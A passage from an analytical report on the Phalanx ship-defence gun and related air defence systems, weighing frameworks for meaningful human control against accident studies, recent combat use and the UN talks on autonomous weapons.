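On predictability, Phalanx follows fixed rules, so it avoids the ICRC's particular worry about machine-learning weapons, whose workings even experts may be unable to explain. But Boulanin and colleagues observe that fixed rules do not make a weapon's effects easy to predict, since these also depend on its surroundings. For example, Jarrett's gun reportedly fired at chaff. A crew can learn about such cases in training, provided its navy records them and passes them on.

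Officers have been held accountable for their decisions, as in the Stark and Yugiri cases. Accountability for the equipment has been weaker, because military secrecy kept the Stark families' claims from going to trial. A navy can punish a sailor for misusing Phalanx, but outsiders have little chance of finding out whether the gun was at fault.

### The same gun under different frameworks

The next table shows how the result for Phalanx, in automatic mode with a sailor at the panel, depends on the framework and the target. Some results are inferences, because most authors discuss the guns only briefly.

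| | Missile | Crewed military aircraft | Small boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | Fails, unless missiles are an exception | Fails | Fails |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Passes with strict limits on target and surroundings | Passes with more doubt, because people are aboard | Passes only if civilian boats are kept out of range |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Passes once states agree an exception | Probably needs approval of each shot | Probably needs approval of each shot |
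| ICRC | Passes if activation is short and supervision effective | Passes on the same terms, if civilian aircraft are kept away | Fails, unless the boat is a naval vessel |
| Docherty | Passes | No verdict | No verdict |

The broad agreement that Phalanx is acceptable is about its use against missiles. Automatic mode doesn't separate missiles from aircraft, so a crew that wants the gun to fire only on missiles has to keep aircraft away from it or switch the mode off.

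Those who judge the gun acceptable against missiles also give different reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini rely on the supervisor's veto. Boulanin and colleagues expect the veto to be weak against a large attack and rely more on the target and the surroundings. The Dutch councils' 2015 report put most weight on decisions made before deployment. If sailors almost never managed to stop a mistaken engagement in time, Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument would lose its main support, but the other two would be weakened much less.

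Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the Dutch approach. They think control at the planning stage can work when commanders already know the target, such as a bridge on a map, but is of little help when a weapon attacks targets that turn up later. All of a ship-defence gun's targets turn up later. Boulanin and colleagues likewise argue that earlier human decisions cannot replace control at the point of use. The Dutch councils can reply that the kind of target is predictable even if the particular missile is not, and that a captain who switches to automatic after a warning is already close to the point of use. This reply is convincing for a gun that crews switch on during an attack, but not for one they leave on throughout a voyage.

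### What the commander decides

Most passes in the scorecard depend on choices the captain and crew make before the gun selects a target. They decide where to sail, which speeds count as threatening, who sits at the panel and when friendly aircraft may come near. Their decision about how long to stay in automatic mode affects the other choices most.

An airliner flies at about 250 metres a second. To be sure that no aircraft flying at that speed will reach the ship while the gun is active, the crew must know about every aircraft within the distance it could cover in that time.

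| Time in automatic mode | Distance the aircraft could cover |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 150 km |
| 1 hour | 900 km |
| 24 hours | 21,600 km |

A warship's radar can cover the first distance if the aircraft is flying high, but not the second, because the curve of the Earth hides even high-flying aircraft beyond roughly 400 kilometres. The third distance is more than halfway around the world. Most aircraft in these areas will never come near the ship, and most of those that do will not fit the gun's profile. But a captain who leaves the gun on for a day can't know at the start what might trigger it, and has to rely on someone to watch throughout and switch it off in time. A captain who turns it on for ten minutes can make most of the judgement in advance.

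The ICRC wants legally binding limits on duration, but neither its 2021 paper nor the other frameworks specify a maximum. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the acceptable time depends on the weapon and its location. This is reasonable, since ten minutes beside a busy airport could be worse than a day in an empty ocean, but it lets a navy call almost any period short.

A timer could enforce this condition so that the crew would not have to remember it. Boulanin and colleagues list automatic deactivation after a set time as a fail-safe mechanism. A gun could, for example, return to manual mode after fifteen minutes unless the crew renewed the setting. No such timer appears in the usual published descriptions of either gun. A navy might not want one, because the time could run out just as a missile arrived, leaving the ship as exposed as the Stark and the Hanit were. A warning before the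 gun changed mode would reduce that danger, but only if someone was at the panel to notice it.

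## 2021: the objection that supervision is too brief to count

Most favourable assessments of the guns rely at least partly on the sailor supervising them at the panel. In February 2021 the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argued that such supervisors often have no real control. Their report, published jointly with the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, covers air defence systems in general, including Phalanx and Goalkeeper.

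Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. First, in a single engagement, the weapon works so fast and in such complex ways that its supervisor cannot deliberate about the target. Second, over the decades, armed forces have handed one task after another to machines, and people have got used to the small role left to them. The second claim is more awkward for defenders of the guns because, if it is right, decades of using such weapons helped to lower the standard that the guns now meet.

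### Twenty-eight systems and two measurements

The report draws on a catalogue of 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated. Eleven are close-in systems, eleven are longer-range area-defence missile systems, and six are defences against ballistic missiles. Watts and Bode (2021) compiled the catalogue, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, from makers' brochures, government fact sheets, press reports and older databases. They warn that these sources are sometimes vague or contradictory about what a system does by itself.

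Each entry gives two rough measures of how much a person can do: the response time, from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can track or engage at once. Bode and Watts chose these figures partly because they could find them, and partly because speed and the number of targets are the main reasons for automating air defence.

| System | Response time | Targets at once |
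|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | 5–6 seconds | Tracks 30, engages 4 |
| Phalanx | No data | Processes 6 |
| Crotale (French) | 6 seconds | Tracks 8 |
| Pantsir-S1 (Russian) | 4–6 seconds | Tracks 20, engages 4 |
| Rapier (British) | 6 seconds | Engages 2 |
| S-400 (Russian) | 9–10 seconds | Engages 36 |
| Patriot (American) | No data | Tracks 100, guides 9 missiles |

Bode and Watts ask how anyone could deliberate about a target, and stop the attack if necessary, in about six seconds. The question is fair, but six seconds is how long the machine takes, and the supervisor can have longer. If Goalkeeper detects a missile early, it has to wait for the missile to come within range, and the supervisor can use that time to deliberate. In manual mode, a faster machine gives the operator more time, because the recommendation to fire appears sooner.

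Goalkeeper's six-second figure includes the firing itself, so in the worst case a supervisor may have less than four seconds before the gun fires its first round.

The catalogue gives no response time for Phalanx, the best-known gun in the debate. A single response time per system also cannot show that human control has declined over the years. The entries on upgrades are better evidence, but they are mixed. The Dutch upgrade of Goalkeeper added algorithms that detect targets and switch between them faster, but also a console that lets the operator track and engage fast boats by hand. Early versions of Phalanx Block 1B, the model with the infrared camera, reportedly needed a person to point the gun at small boats. If so, Phalanx did not choose its own targets when used against boats, at least at first.

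### Five aircraft destroyed by mistake

Public sources seldom describe what air defence crews do on an ordinary day, but investigators and journalists have looked closely at the disasters. Bode and Watts studied four systems whose missiles brought down three airliners and two friendly military aircraft.

| Aircraft | System | What the crew or system took it for | Time to decide | Who or what fired | Deaths |
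|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis, on USS Vincennes | An Iranian F-14 fighter | About 4 minutes | The captain decided | 290 |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | A missile that homes on radars | About 1 minute | The crew decided | 2 |
| US Navy F-18, 2003 | Patriot | A ballistic missile | Not reported | The system, automatically | 1 |
| Malaysia Airlines MH17, 2014 | Buk, a Russian-made mobile system | Probably a military transport | Not known | Not known | 298 |
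| Ukraine International PS752, 2020 | Tor-M1, a short-range Russian-made system | A cruise missile, according to Iran | About 10 seconds | Probably the operator | 176 |

The Vincennes case followed from the attack on the Stark, after which the United States loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf and gave captains more freedom to fire first. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. The crew believed an F-14 was descending towards them, but their own system showed the aircraft climbing.

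Part of the confusion came from a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis first assigned it 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 and gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. The frigate USS Sides, which had no Aegis, was receiving the same radar data over a link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane.

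The crews that shot down MH17 and PS752 had much less information. The Buk launcher in eastern Ukraine was apparently working alone, without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it. The Tor crew near Tehran had heard repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles, hours after Iran had attacked bases housing American troops. According to an Iranian commander, the operator tried to get authorisation but could not reach his superiors. Bode and Watts infer that the Tor was in manual mode, since an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse them.

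The F-18 is the only clear case of a weapon firing without anyone deciding to fire. People decided to fire in at least two of the other four cases, and probably in a third. The disasters are therefore poor evidence that requiring a person to approve each shot would keep people safe. Bode and Watts would agree, because they think the difference between approving a shot and vetoing one can disappear when the machine sets the pace. But lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, a long time in air defence, and still fired.

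Bode and Watts picked the most prominent failures and did not compare them with occasions when a supervisor noticed a mistake and stopped it, which limits what their cases can show. They describe the dynamics as representative of other disasters, including the loss of Korean Air Lines 007 in 1983. That is an odd example of people failing to supervise an air defence system, because a Soviet fighter pilot shot the airliner down.

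### Patriot crews and over-trust

The best evidence about supervisors comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years and led the US Army's study of its Patriot crews after the 2003 accidents.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost any risk of error was acceptable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks, and Hawley found in early studies that its software handled unusual situations badly. The army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

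That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The official success rates were 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel, although a congressional report later put the overall figure below 9%. The army came out of the war confident, and it cut the training of Patriot crews and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about this use of automation, but failed to persuade the people who designed the system and its training.

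During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. The software classified one of them, a Tornado, as a radar-homing missile, using criteria based on such missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft did not answer the IFF query. According to the British Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

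After that accident, commanders tried to add a human check. They left Patriot in automatic mode but kept its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. When a false missile track appeared, probably because of radar interference, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot. But in automatic mode the order amounted to permission to fire, and a launcher fired at once. Since there was no ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker picked up the F-18 instead.

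An army general described the underlying problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that almost always works. A long run of successes makes them complacent, so they stop making checks. They also lose the feel for the job they had when doing it by hand, so they take longer to notice a problem and step in. He thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and that with a badly trained crew the system is automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

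Hawley's warning carries more weight than most explanations of accidents because he wrote it eleven years beforehand. But he describes only one weapon, and nobody ran a trial comparing better-trained crews with others. Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the share of friendly targets precisely. Two in eleven gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

Over-trust was one of several causes. The British inquiry also listed the Tornado's IFF equipment and the Patriot battery's isolation from other units as factors. Ding (2024) puts more weight on procurement, arguing that senior officials' and contractors' choices about how to develop software were central to both the Patriot and the Vincennes accidents. On his account, the problems began years before the crews used the systems.

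The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite error when they disregarded a correct reading from the machine. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) treats over-trust and under-trust as inherent risks of working with autonomous systems. A supervisor who learned from the Patriot cases to doubt the computer could repeat the Vincennes crew's mistake, and a few seconds hardly seem enough to tell which error is the greater danger.

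### The three conditions and a Phalanx operator

Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control at the moment of use, in addition to the power to abort:

- The operator understands how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses.
- The operator understands the surrounding situation well enough to judge a target.
- The operator can scrutinise the system's choice instead of simply trusting it, for example by checking it against another source.

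Phalanx could do well on the first condition. Patriot runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code for managing an air battle, and no operator can hold it all in mind. A sailor can learn the three tests of motion that Phalanx applies, and the cases those tests get wrong, such as helicopters and chaff. Navies do not publish enough about their training to show whether sailors do learn them.

Whether the second condition is met depends on the ship. On a destroyer, the sailor at the panel works among people who follow the radar picture and know which friendly aircraft are flying. Because Phalanx is self-contained, it can also be easily bolted onto a supply ship, which may have no such team. Its operator there could be nearly as isolated as the crews of the Buk and the Tor, which would make the gun harder to supervise well.

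The third condition is hard to meet mainly because of the target's speed. A fast missile leaves the operator a fraction of a second, which is too short to check anything. A slower one leaves about seven seconds, enough to remember that a friendly helicopter is due back but not to call it on the radio. Only a boat is slow enough for a proper check.

If the conditions are taken literally, nobody has meaningful control over Phalanx when it fires at a fast missile at short notice, even in manual mode. Bode and Watts want international law to treat the conditions as hard limits on the development of autonomous weapons. They suggest that this would also make operators' jobs possible to do. This is plausible for Patriot, whose crews could have had better training and a minute to use it. It is less plausible for Phalanx, which is meant to fire in the last few seconds before a missile hits, because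 training can't give its operators more time.

### What carries over to a close-in gun

None of the four failure studies involves a close-in gun, and the clearest of the important differences is range. An airliner cruising at 33,000 feet, the height one analyst mentions in discussing MH17, is about 10 kilometres up, nearly seven times the effective range of Phalanx. The gun could not have caused that disaster on any setting. But aircraft near an airport fly low enough to come within range of a ship in a harbour or close to shore.

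The F-18 accident also depended on the missile's seeker. Phalanx's darts have no seeker, so if the gun fires at a false track, they cannot home in on a real aircraft elsewhere, though they can still hit whatever lies along their path.

Misclassification carries over to Phalanx more directly. Bode and Watts explain that designers cannot make a target profile too precise, because the system would then ignore a real missile that flew a little slower or came from an unexpected angle. A looser profile catches more missiles but also more friendly aircraft. Phalanx's profile is loose, and the gun lacks even the imperfect IFF check that failed to protect the Tornado. The airliner that the Vincennes destroyed was flying towards the ship on a constant bearing, the kind of motion Phalanx looks for.

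Boredom and confusion about modes are risks with Phalanx too. A sailor may watch it for months without seeing a hostile missile, and the Stark's captain told reporters the wrong mode for his ship's gun. On a ship with several mounts and modes, somebody could easily give an order like the one that destroyed the F-18.

Better organisation might reduce these dangers. Hawley's examples of organisations that stay alert in risky work include nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Navies therefore evidently know how to create such crews, but this does not show that the people who watch Phalanx are part of one.

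The idea that more time would solve the problem does not carry over well. The captains of the Vincennes and the Sides had the same data and about the same number of minutes, but only the captain of the Vincennes fired. The Sides captain's decision is the study's best evidence that human judgement can work, but it was made at a greater distance and with more time than a close-in gun ever allows.

### The unspoken norm

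Bode and Watts use "norm" to mean an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour. They argue that armed forces created one without debating it, by using air defence systems for decades while the supervisor's role shrank. A low standard was already in daily use when diplomats in Geneva began to discuss how much human control to require.

American law on missile defence offers the strongest support for this. Since 1987 it has required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before such a system uses lethal fire, but nobody has defined what such a decision involves. In Hawley's experience, officials and developers thought the requirement for human control was met even by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

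But some changes in practice have strengthened human control. After the F-18 accident, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and in 2017 Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force. The navy spent seven years on research after the Vincennes disaster and redesigned the Aegis displays. Bode and Watts count such measures as tactical changes that did not address the larger question. That may be true, but a norm that steadily weakened human control should have made such measures less likely.

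Another possible explanation is that people tolerate having very little time to veto the guns' fire because the usual target is a missile over the sea, but would reject the same limit for a weapon that attacks vehicles in a town. If so, they have accepted a narrow exception rather than a lower standard for weapons in general. Bode and Watts do not separate these two possibilities, and an unspoken norm is hard to test because a lack of objections is consistent with both.

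A government that cited old air defence systems to justify new weapons would be better evidence. Watts comes close to an example in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a 2023 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry. He quotes the American delegation in Geneva, which pointed in 2020 to decades of "substantial State practice in using autonomous functions and features" in weapons. He also notes that American statements there have regularly implied that nobody should stigmatise autonomy. The delegation made this argument from precedent openly, and anyone can answer it in the same forum.

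### Control beforehand or control in use

The main reply to Bode and Watts is that people control these weapons mostly before they fire, which builds on the Dutch councils' emphasis on earlier decisions. Puscas quotes a 2020 text from the GGE, according to which effective human control "may not necessarily equate to direct, manual control" and can come from limits on the weapon and its surroundings. On this view, a six-second veto is a last precaution, and its weakness does not prove that control is missing.

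Bode and Watts accept that such limits matter, but they call control through the operator "the decisive element" because it applies when somebody uses the weapon against a particular target, whereas earlier decisions rest on assumptions that can turn out to be wrong. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft even though its designers had set its target criteria and its commanders had set rules for its use. Puscas makes a similar point about the operator's console, which lets a person step in when other forms of control fail or circumstances change.

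This answer shows that earlier control can fail, but not that a supervisor can make up for the failure. Bode and Watts argue the reverse in much of the report. If operators are "set up to fail", as Bode and Watts put it, they are a poor choice for the decisive element. The two could reply that they are describing what control requires, not what navies can deliver, so a weapon that cannot meet the requirement is not under human control. That position is consistent, but it would also make the gun unacceptable against fast missiles, where a mistake about the target is least likely and waiting for a person could sink the ship.

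Hawley, their most important source, draws a different conclusion from the same accidents. He supports a high degree of automation against large missile attacks, and warns that a supervisor who interferes too much can also cause harm. He thinks Safeguard's automatic mode suited its mission, and that the trouble began when the army used much the same mode in crowded airspace without considering the difference. He wants crews to expect the system to be wrong sometimes, and to train on hard cases instead of rote drills.

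That reasoning fits the close-in guns better than a single rule about supervisors does. A ship alone on the open sea, with missiles approaching and no friendly aircraft nearby, is in something like Safeguard's position, and a weak veto does little harm. A ship among friendly aircraft is in Patriot's position, and its crew has to keep the gun out of automatic mode until the aircraft are clear. The veto adds little protection in either situation, so people who defend the guns mainly because a sailor can override them are relying on the weakest of the four grounds.

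How crews behave is still largely unknown. Watts was more cautious in his 2023 evidence than in the 2021 report, writing that operators "on certain occasions" appeared to have lost their grasp of the situation. He also conceded that researchers generally cannot verify from public sources what part an operator plays in authorising a strike. He asked the British government to publish more about this, and suggested as a model the briefing American officials had given in Geneva on their land-based defence against rockets and mortars.

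## 2023 to 2026: combat use and a wider set of targets

Since 2023, Phalanx has shot down a missile at sea, and its land version has fired almost daily over a capital city. Armed forces have said very little about what the crews were doing when the guns fired.

The USS Gravely intercepted a Houthi missile with its Phalanx in January 2024, more than forty years after the gun first went to sea. RTX calls this the gun's first engagement at sea. That contradicts the usual account of the Jarrett, unless the company counts only shots at real attackers. Before the Gravely's interception, navies had judged the gun's ability to stop missiles mainly from trials.

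American destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At the missiles' likely speed, eight miles is about 42 seconds of flight, while this missile was about six seconds away. Jan van Tol, a retired US Navy captain, told Military Times that it might have flown so low that the ship detected it late. He also thought the crew might have fired the ship's 5-inch gun and missed.

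A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 kilometres away, about 80 seconds before impact. If the Gravely detected the missile anywhere near that distance, the crew had time to put Phalanx in whichever mode they wanted. The navy has not said when the ship detected the missile, which mode the gun was in or what part the operator played in the firing. Press reports call the gun "automated", but that describes the equipment, not its setting that night.

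The missile that threatened the Gravely was probably subsonic and CENTCOM reported only one, so an alert sailor in manual mode could probably have fired in time. The ship's escape therefore does not prove that ships need automatic firing. Automatic mode is best justified when several missiles arrive at once, and Van Tol said it remained to be seen how crews and their weapons would handle that situation.

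### Later attacks on ships

The Gravely's shot appears to be the only kill at sea since 2023 that American officials have publicly credited to Phalanx. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* describes it as the second time a Houthi weapon had come within reach of a coalition warship's guns. The first was on 9 January 2024, when the British destroyer HMS Diamond shot down seven drones. Diamond carries other guns besides Phalanx, so this is not a confirmed Phalanx engagement.

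In June 2025 two attack drones got within a mile of the destroyer USS Thomas Hudner while it was helping to defend Israel. A missile hit the first, revealing a second that was already too close for the ship's missiles. According to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel*, the combat management system "decided" to use the 5-inch gun, which hit the drone a few hundred feet away with its third shot. It is unclear from that wording whether a sailor approved the choice. If nobody did, the ship's main gun was used as an automatic close-in gun, and a rule written only for close-in guns would not have covered it.

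The war with Iran that began in February 2026 brought many more attacks. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles. *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) credits another destroyer, USS Frank E. Petersen Jr., with warding off scores of missiles and drones. These totals do not show which weapons the crews used.

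On 7 May Iranian forces launched missiles, drones and small boats at three American destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM (2026) reported that its forces had eliminated the threats and that nothing had hit the ships, but did not name the weapons they had used. Pulse Nigeria's *US Navy destroys Iranian missile facilities following attack on ships* (2026) lists Phalanx among them, but without official confirmation this is weak evidence that it was used.

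An official video shows a close-in gun firing aboard USS Bainbridge on 19 March, during the war. CENTCOM's *USS Bainbridge Conducts a CWIS Pre-Action Calibration* (2026) makes clear that the crew was preparing the gun, not engaging an attacker.

| Case | Did a close-in gun fire? | Distance from the ship | Mode and human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Gravely, January 2024 | Yes, according to US officials | Less than a nautical mile | Not released |
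| USS Thomas Hudner, June 2025 | The 5-inch gun made the last kill | A few hundred feet | Combat system "decided"; human role unclear |
| Three destroyers, May 2026 | Unconfirmed press report | Not released | Not released |

### Crewed aircraft and Amnesty's answer

Everything Phalanx is known or reported to have shot down in this period was uncrewed. But the claim that it is an anti-materiel weapon has to hold for everything it could fire at, which in automatic mode includes crewed aircraft.

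In April 2023, Verity Coyle of the human rights organisation Amnesty International gave evidence to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee of Britain's House of Lords (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She defined a killer robot as a system that gathers information from sensors, compares it with a target profile and applies force without human intervention in that step. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition. But when a committee member asked for an example, she named the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as the closest and said it would not be long before all the parts of the process came together.

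Lord Hamilton then pointed out that the Royal Navy already had Phalanx and asked whether Coyle would scrap it. She said she wanted to ban weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target human beings. Hamilton replied that an aircraft attacking a ship would have a human being in it. Coyle answered that missile control systems were already in use under the law of war. When the chair concluded that she would ban Phalanx, she said, "If it is targeting humans, yes."

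How Coyle's answer applies to Phalanx depends on what counts as targeting humans. If it means using a profile that describes a human body, the ban would not apply, because Phalanx doesn't do that. If it includes firing at an occupied vehicle, the ban would cover Phalanx whenever a crewed aircraft could set off automatic mode. Hamilton had asked about an occupied aircraft, which suggests the broader meaning. But soon afterwards Coyle said that certain missile defence systems needed rigorous testing and narrow limits on their targets, area and activation periods, which sounds like a proposal to regulate them.

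She may have been improvising, since few people have a ready answer about a gun that is aimed at missiles but can also kill a pilot. Amnesty belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which in a 2020 paper judged Phalanx acceptable for use against missiles but did not say whether it was acceptable against aircraft.

The exchange is also modest evidence that familiarity affects the debate. Coyle's definition covered a gun that had been at sea for 43 years, yet until a politician mentioned the gun, she spoke of such weapons as if they were still about to arrive. She might still have had a good reason to treat the gun differently, but her definition made no exception for it.

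Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher who gave evidence alongside her, suggested one. She told the committee that the new systems were so troubling because they could learn and adapt, and that autonomy was not the only problem. Phalanx does not learn or adapt, but landmines do not learn either, and Taddeo noted that they are among the automatic weapons that are not allowed.

### Boats and people on shore

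Small boats usually have people aboard and are a threat to warships. Three days before the attack in the Strait of Hormuz, American helicopters hit six Iranian boats that were threatening merchant ships, according to AFP's *US says downed Iranian missiles and drones, destroyed six boats* (2026). A ship's crew may therefore have other ways to stop boats before they come within range of Phalanx.

If a boat gets close, the operator has to decide whether it is attacking. For missiles, the designers have made most of that decision in advance by choosing a profile that few harmless objects fit, but any profile of speed and course that fits attacking boats would also fit many harmless ones.

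The gun's infrared camera can show how many people are aboard and perhaps what they are carrying, but not what they intend. To judge that, the operator also needs the result of any radio warning and some knowledge of local traffic. If the operator makes the choice, a mistake is easier to trace to a person. But the operator is then knowingly firing at people, so "anti-materiel" is the wrong description of the gun in this role.

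The sellers of Russia's AK-630M-2, a 30-millimetre ship gun, also advertise it for use against personnel on shore. A sailor would presumably choose where to aim, because a radar set to detect fast objects approaching a ship would ignore somebody standing on a beach. The advertising therefore doesn't show that the gun can select people automatically. But a navy could use a legal exemption for all "close-in weapon systems" to cover a gun firing at soldiers, so an exemption would have to specify the target and the mode.

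### Drones and the speed limits

Drones seem to suit the anti-materiel argument well, since nobody is inside them, but it is difficult to distinguish them from other aircraft. A typical propeller-driven attack drone flies at about 180 kilometres an hour (50 metres a second), roughly a sixth of the speed of the missile that approached the Gravely. Many helicopters and light aircraft fly at speeds similar to the drone's.

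With a high minimum target speed meant for missiles, Phalanx would not engage many slow aircraft that carry people. The crew would need to lower that minimum for Phalanx to engage drones automatically, and some of those aircraft would then match the target profile. Adding drones to the target set could therefore put more people at risk.

The supervisor gets more time against a drone. At 50 metres a second, a drone takes about 30 seconds to cross the gun's effective range, which is long enough for the supervisor to look at it through the camera. That would be a good reason to require the supervisor to approve each shot against a single drone, but not against a dozen arriving together.

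It is hard to tell from official sources whether navies have changed how the gun selects targets. Kunstmann's 2025 article for the US Navy mentions a simulation for planning live-fire tests and work to integrate upgrades with Aegis so that Phalanx can coordinate with the ship's other defences. She does not describe a software or sensor change since 2023 that alters target selection. Budget documents or test reports might describe one. A navy might not need one, though, because an operator can already change the speed limits by hand.

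### Phalanx on land

The US Army mounts Phalanx on a trailer to protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. This version is usually called C-RAM, for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. According to the Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), C-RAM's radar can detect and engage targets autonomously. The system begins tracking an object only after determining that it threatens the protected area.

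This should work well for mortar bombs and unguided rockets, which cannot steer. A computer can therefore work out where they will land, and an airliner does not follow the same kind of path. In its original role, the land gun probably had a tighter target profile than the naval one. It loses much of that advantage when used against drones, because a drone can turn at any moment and its landing point is much harder to predict.

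An attack on Kabul airport in August 2021 is consistent with the manual's description. Defense Daily reported that C-RAM destroyed one of five rockets, that three fell outside the airfield and that one landed inside it without endangering anyone. The gun may not have fired at the three that fell outside because they were going to miss, or it may have fired and failed to hit them.

The human role is less clear. The manual says that a platoon leader can deal with the base commander for "engagement authorization", and recommends placing a leader in the operations centre to speed up identification and clearance to fire. But the same passage discusses locating where the enemy fired from, so some of this may concern returning fire. A mortar bomb is often in the air for only about half a minute, which would leave a commander little time to approve each interception, so it seems more likely that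 permission to intercept is given in advance.

Falling rounds are a greater danger on land than at sea. Raytheon acknowledged in an undated brochure that in populated areas the outgoing rounds might be as dangerous as the incoming ones. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* explains that the army's self-destructing rounds are meant to protect people on the base and in nearby towns.

Self-destruction reduces the danger but does not remove it. A five-second burst at the full rate contains 375 rounds. If one round in a hundred failed to destroy itself, a figure chosen only for illustration, three or four would come down intact, and unlike the solid darts that ships fire, these rounds contain explosive. Fragments of the other rounds and the remains of the target would also fall.

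### Firing over Baghdad

The American embassy in Baghdad, in the middle of a large city, relied heavily on C-RAM during the war with Iran. Reports differ on how many rockets it stopped in an attack on 7 March 2026. An Iraqi official told Reuters (2026) that it shot down one, while security sources cited in Channels TV's *Rocket Attack Intercepted Over US Embassy In Baghdad* (2026) said it intercepted three of four. A week later, a strike hit the gun itself. A security source quoted in Shafaq News' *Rocket attack hits US Embassy compound in Baghdad* (2026) said the gun was destroyed, but Misbar (2026), a fact-checking organisation that studied the footage, found that the radar dome was destroyed and the gun partly damaged.

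On 17 March a witness saw C-RAM shoot down two drones while a third struck inside the compound, according to The Express Tribune's *Drones, rockets fired at US embassy in Baghdad, security sources say* (2026). So the embassy either had another working gun or had repaired the first one quickly. Shafaq News' *US Embassy activates C-RAM after drone detected over Baghdad Green Zone* (2026) reports that C-RAM was used almost daily in March and failed to shoot down a drone on 28 April.

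Many engagements in a short period could provide the evidence about reliability and supervision that is missing at sea, but only if the army released its records of modes used, rounds fired, aborted engagements and injuries on the ground. Army Recognition's *US Army C-RAM Proves Counter-Drone Role Against Iranian Drone Attack* praises the gun's performance in Baghdad but says that official details of its operations remain limited.

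Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm in war, found that debris from an intercepted drone injured at least two people in western Baghdad on 30 March. Local sources credited Iraqi forces with that interception, not the embassy's gun. Airwars also says falling drone debris reportedly injured up to two people, including a child, in the northern city of Erbil on 4 March. Intercepting the drones may still have been right, since a drone that reaches its target may kill more people. But a crew firing over a city has to weigh harm to civilians that a crew far out at sea can usually ignore.

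Air traffic is the other difference. The naval gun has an effective range of 1,490 metres, and an airliner on a standard three-degree descent is below that height for roughly the last 28 kilometres of its flight. A gun near an airport may therefore have civilian aircraft within reach every few minutes. The American air safety regulator, the FAA, has barred US operators from flying below 32,000 feet over Iraq until October 2027, partly because of military operations that are unlikely to be coordinated effectively with civil aviation. The rule does not bind foreign airlines, and it must be mainly about other weapons, because 32,000 feet is far beyond the reach of Phalanx.

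A captain who is worried about stray rounds or passing aircraft can often move the ship, but an embassy can't move, so its gun crew depends on better ammunition, a tighter target profile and whatever control the authorities have over the sky. People who accept Phalanx on land as well as at sea must think that empty surroundings aren't essential, and that the nature of the target or the number of lives the gun saves can make up for firing it over a city.

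## 2024 to 2026: defensive guns in the treaty talks

A government that wants to keep its ship-defence guns when negotiating rules on autonomous weapons can ask for a definition that leaves the guns out, or accept a broad definition and make sure that the guns can meet the rules attached to it. Members of the GGE in Geneva argued for both approaches between 2024 and 2026. The choice affects many weapons besides Phalanx and Goalkeeper, because defensive systems are the most common weapons with autonomous functions, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a web page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

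Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a draft called the "rolling text" as the talks went on. It opened with a characterization, the working description of which systems count as lethal autonomous weapon systems. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in November 2024 the group provisionally agreed on a version covering systems that could "identify and/or select" a target and engage it.

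### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, narrowed this to systems that do all three things: identify, select and engage. It also contained three clarifications that affect ship-defence guns:

- A system still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. A navy could not argue that its sailors had already chosen Phalanx's targets by setting the speed limits.
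- A system still counts if people use it only to destroy objects, or in some other way that kills nobody. Firing only at missiles would not take a gun out.
- The group could change the characterization later, and might exclude "certain types of systems".

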